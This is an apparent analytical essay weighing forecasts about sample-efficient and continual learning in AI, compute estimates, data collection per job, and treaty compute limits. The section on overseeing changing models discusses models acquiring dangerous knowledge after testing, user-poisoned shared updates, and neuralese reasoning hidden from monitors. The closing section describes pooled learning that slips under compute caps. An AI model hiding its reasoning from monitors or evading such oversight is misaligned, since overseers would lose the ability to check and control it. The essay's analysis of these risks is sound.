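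The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but not how little computation it needs. Byrnes roughly guesses that someone will find it in 5 to 25 years. To explain why nobody has found it yet, Byrnes points to simple ideas that could have come many years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, but concedes that such delays are rare when so much money is at stake.

Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a code library. METR's finding that AI has considerably sped up progress at Anthropic makes this look wrong. If language models help to find the new algorithm, it may arrive sooner than Byrnes expects, but it is more likely to appear first in a lab with huge data centers than in a basement.

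### Whether efficient learning would be cheap

Most known ways to learn more from less data use more computation. The Slowrun ensemble, for example, needed less text but trained far more parameters on it, and EfficientZero V2 simulates many possible moves for each real one. The LessWrong post that disputes Byrnes's reading of the sample-efficiency gap concludes that training a human-level system would probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than a consumer graphics card could provide.

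Byrnes replied that the low estimate comes mainly from how much computation the brain seems to do, rather than from its sample efficiency. A different kind of algorithm might not involve the same trade-off. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on an estimate that is very hard to check. Greenblatt's figure for a human lifetime is already 15 times Byrnes's training budget.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt also objects that the first version of a new algorithm would be crude and would need a large cluster. Greenblatt expects someone to use such a cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier.

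AlphaZero gives a rough idea of how much computation separates a skilled human from a superhuman system. Greenblatt places a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation, so crossing the gap took roughly 30 to 300 times more computation. For future AI near the level of top humans, Greenblatt expects a slower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gap would take about 38,000 times more.

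Whether progress would be gradual depends on how much computation the first human-level system needed. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10²² operations are enough for human level, a lab capable of 10²⁷ operations would have 50,000 times that amount, enough to go far beyond human level in one training run. If the first human-level system needed 10²⁶, the lab could use only ten times more, and would then have to wait for more chips or better software.

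Another commenter thinks the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. If there were 20 of them, researchers might find them one at a time, and each would make AI somewhat better. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of these improvements probably couldn't do anything impressive that language models can't already do. A third commenter adds that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

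### What past improvements suggest

The history of language models gives some evidence about whether progress comes from a few big ideas or many small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small experiments explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others explain less than another factor of 10. Together these account for a factor of less than 100, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

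According to MIT FutureTech's summary of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and better choices of model size, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. Byrnes takes this as modest support for a sudden jump, because if developers quickly get close to the limit of one kind of algorithm, most large gains have to come from switching to another kind.

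But the transformer's advantage grew over several years, as developers built larger computers, rather than in a sudden jump in 2017. Those computers now exist, so a similar discovery today wouldn't have to wait for them. It might still look unimpressive in small experiments, though, and a lab might be reluctant to commit a large training run to it. These figures also measure savings in computation, so they are weak evidence of how quickly sample efficiency could improve.

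### One model that learns every job

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes a different way for AI to improve suddenly. Once models can learn on the job, copies of one model would take different jobs throughout the economy, learn from them as people do and combine what they learn. The model would in effect be "learning how to do every single job in the world", and Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent even without further algorithmic progress.

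If a million copies each worked 40 hours a week, they would gain 40 million hours of experience a week, or about 20,000 years of full-time work. They might also combine lessons from a thousand different jobs, more than any person has done. For example, what one copy learned from scheduling nurses might help another schedule flight crews, and few people have done both jobs.

Cursor Tab already pools experience, but it learns from hundreds of millions of similar events. Patel's mechanism requires each copy to learn something different from its own job, so each has to learn from very little data. Even with better sample efficiency, the developer would need a reliable way to combine thousands of different lessons without causing the forgetting that Wang and colleagues observed. Averaging the weights of separately trained copies usually fails. Many lessons would also be confidential or apply to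 only one company.

### Reasons to expect a more gradual change

Patel expects a broken early version of continual learning to come out long before one that learns like a person, because labs have an incentive to release innovations quickly. A commenter who worked on *AI 2027* notes that progress in that scenario is also gradual. Developers first add weekly training on recent work, then make it daily, and several months later replace this clumsy method with a better one.

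The history of RLVR suggests that a new method can take a long time to develop but then spread quickly. Patel points out that training a model on math and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple, yet OpenAI took almost two years after GPT-4 to release o1, its first model trained this way. DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025, and by the end of that year the method was central to training at every leading lab. A breakthrough in sample efficiency might therefore give its inventor a lead of only months, unless the inventor kept it secret.

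RLVR also improved some skills much more than others. Better sample efficiency could have similarly uneven effects, because models have other weaknesses besides slow learning. In the 2025 comment, Greenblatt argues that models were also bad at telling whether they had done a task well. If an assistant misjudges its own work, learning faster would also make it pick up bad habits faster.

Companies would also have to fit the new systems into their work. One Astral Codex Ten commenter points out that if each company's copy learned separately, the company would have to start over whenever the developer released a better base model. A model that spent four months learning a company's procedures might be out of date by the time it finished. The company could keep its records and train the new model on them, which would be much easier if learning were efficient.

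### Whether a learning algorithm would transfer

Forethought expects a learning algorithm that AI develops on digital tasks to work in the rest of the economy too, even though a trained network often fails outside its own field. Its examples of this kind of transfer are AlphaZero, the transformer and the human brain. It argues that AI companies are in a much better position to achieve transfer than evolution was, because they can deliberately test for it.

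This is a strong argument that such an algorithm could learn many kinds of work, but it doesn't show that it would learn all of them efficiently. The transformer works for robots, but robots still need far more demonstrations than a person does. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred from chess to Go, which also has fixed rules and no hidden information. For StarCraft, where players can't see most of the map, DeepMind used a different method and started with human games.

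The human example is also slightly misleading, because people invented accounting and writing and adapted both over centuries to what human minds can learn. An AI would have to learn work that people designed for themselves.

Forethought thinks AI will probably match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion, but is unsure whether training from scratch will reach that level. The improvement could instead come from in-context learning, synthetic data or an entirely new approach. These gains would transfer differently, because in-context learning can use whatever a model already knows, while synthetic practice is limited by the quality of the simulation.

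### Recording a thousand workers per job

An efficient learner would still need some data from each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience.

The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people × 4 months is 333 years. At 40 hours a week, each person would record about 690 hours, for a total of 690,000. If a person takes 10,000 hours to master the job, the recordings contain 69 times as much experience. That would be plenty for a model that learns as efficiently as a person and perhaps enough for one 50 times less efficient, but not for one 1,000 times less efficient.

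However, 300 years of experience from one four-month period is less varied than it sounds. Recordings of accountants from May to August would include none of the main American tax season. None of the 1,000 workers would be recorded long enough to show how a decision turned out three years later. A recording of an experienced nurse also shows only what the nurse did, not what would have happened if the nurse had done something else, so the model would probably also need some supervised practice, as human trainees do.

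Forethought accepts that skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. It is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data. A company's records may be its main advantage over competitors, and today AI companies attract business customers by promising never to train on customers' data.

Forethought proposes two kinds of deal. An AI company could pay a business more for its data than the business ever expected to earn from it, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Or it could train a separate model that only that business could use. The second deal is easier to agree to, but it would prevent the pooling that makes Patel's scenario powerful. If a hundred law firms had exclusive models, each firm would have to teach its model from its own cases.

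Even an exclusive deal could fail if the business didn't trust the AI company to honor it. Employees might refuse to record work that would be used to replace them, and privacy law might restrict the use of customer data, though Forethought doubts that legal barriers would matter much. It mainly expects competition to overcome this resistance, because once one company automates its work, its rivals will find it hard not to do the same. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

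A year seems optimistic for work that depends on rare events or long delays, even if every company cooperates. The argument from competition is also much weaker for courts, schools and government offices, which can't lose customers to a faster rival in the same way.

### Overseeing a model that keeps changing

Developers currently test a model before releasing it and assume its weights will stay the same. A model that learned on the job could fail a test of dangerous biology knowledge on Monday, work with biologists all week and pass on Friday. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that an AI may later figure out something it didn't understand during a test.

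If a full set of tests took two weeks and the model changed every day, the results would be for a version 14 updates old. A developer could collect lessons for a few weeks and test the updated model before releasing it, but this would delay the use of everything the copies had learned. Testers could also measure how much a model learns about a dangerous subject in a week of study, as well as what it knows at the start.

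In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel pictures a model in late 2027 that learns from everyone who uses it. A user who taught it something harmful could then affect other people's copies, so developers would have to check what went into each update as well as how the updated model behaved.

Some routes to better learning could also make a model's reasoning harder to read. Current models mostly reason in words, which people and monitoring software can inspect. Forethought expects much better in-context learning to require *neuralese*, in which a model stores its thoughts as lists of numbers instead of text. Greenblatt considers this a plausible route to continual learning but warns that it would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

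Byrnes's scenario leaves the least time to deal with any of this. The new kind of AI would seem unimportant until shortly before it became superintelligent, and its developers might never release an earlier version that outsiders could study. A group with a secret lead could pause to run tests, but Byrnes expects this would gain it months at best. He therefore wants researchers to develop safety methods and secure test procedures before the new approach looks important. If Greenblatt is right, researchers would have at least a year to learn from weaker systems.

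### Limits on computing power

Governments could try to slow dangerous AI by limiting the computation used in training, since large data centers are expensive and hard to hide. Better algorithms weaken this limit because developers can do more with the same number of operations. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a system that once required 10²⁶ operations will need 10²³ after about six years.

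MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the requirement has recently fallen much faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At those rates, the same 1,000-fold reduction would take 1.7 to 2.5 years. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. Without them, the commenter expects a rate similar to the older estimate of a factor of 3 a year.

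Byrnes thinks a breakthrough could make such limits almost useless. If ten chips were enough, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and knowing what every giant data center was doing would help only a little. The LessWrong post argues otherwise, predicting that efficient learning will take more computation rather than less.

Limits on computing power would also slow some algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek benefited most from innovations that work best at large scale, so a developer restricted to small training runs would have gained less from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this pattern as moderate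 evidence that restricting algorithmic research would be ineffective without limits on computing power.

A treaty would also have to define a training run. Today, developers can usually separate training from inference, but a model that learned on the job would do both at once. If a million copies each used 10²¹ operations in a month of work and then pooled what they learned, the total would be 10²⁷, ten times the treaty's limit, though no single copy came close to it.
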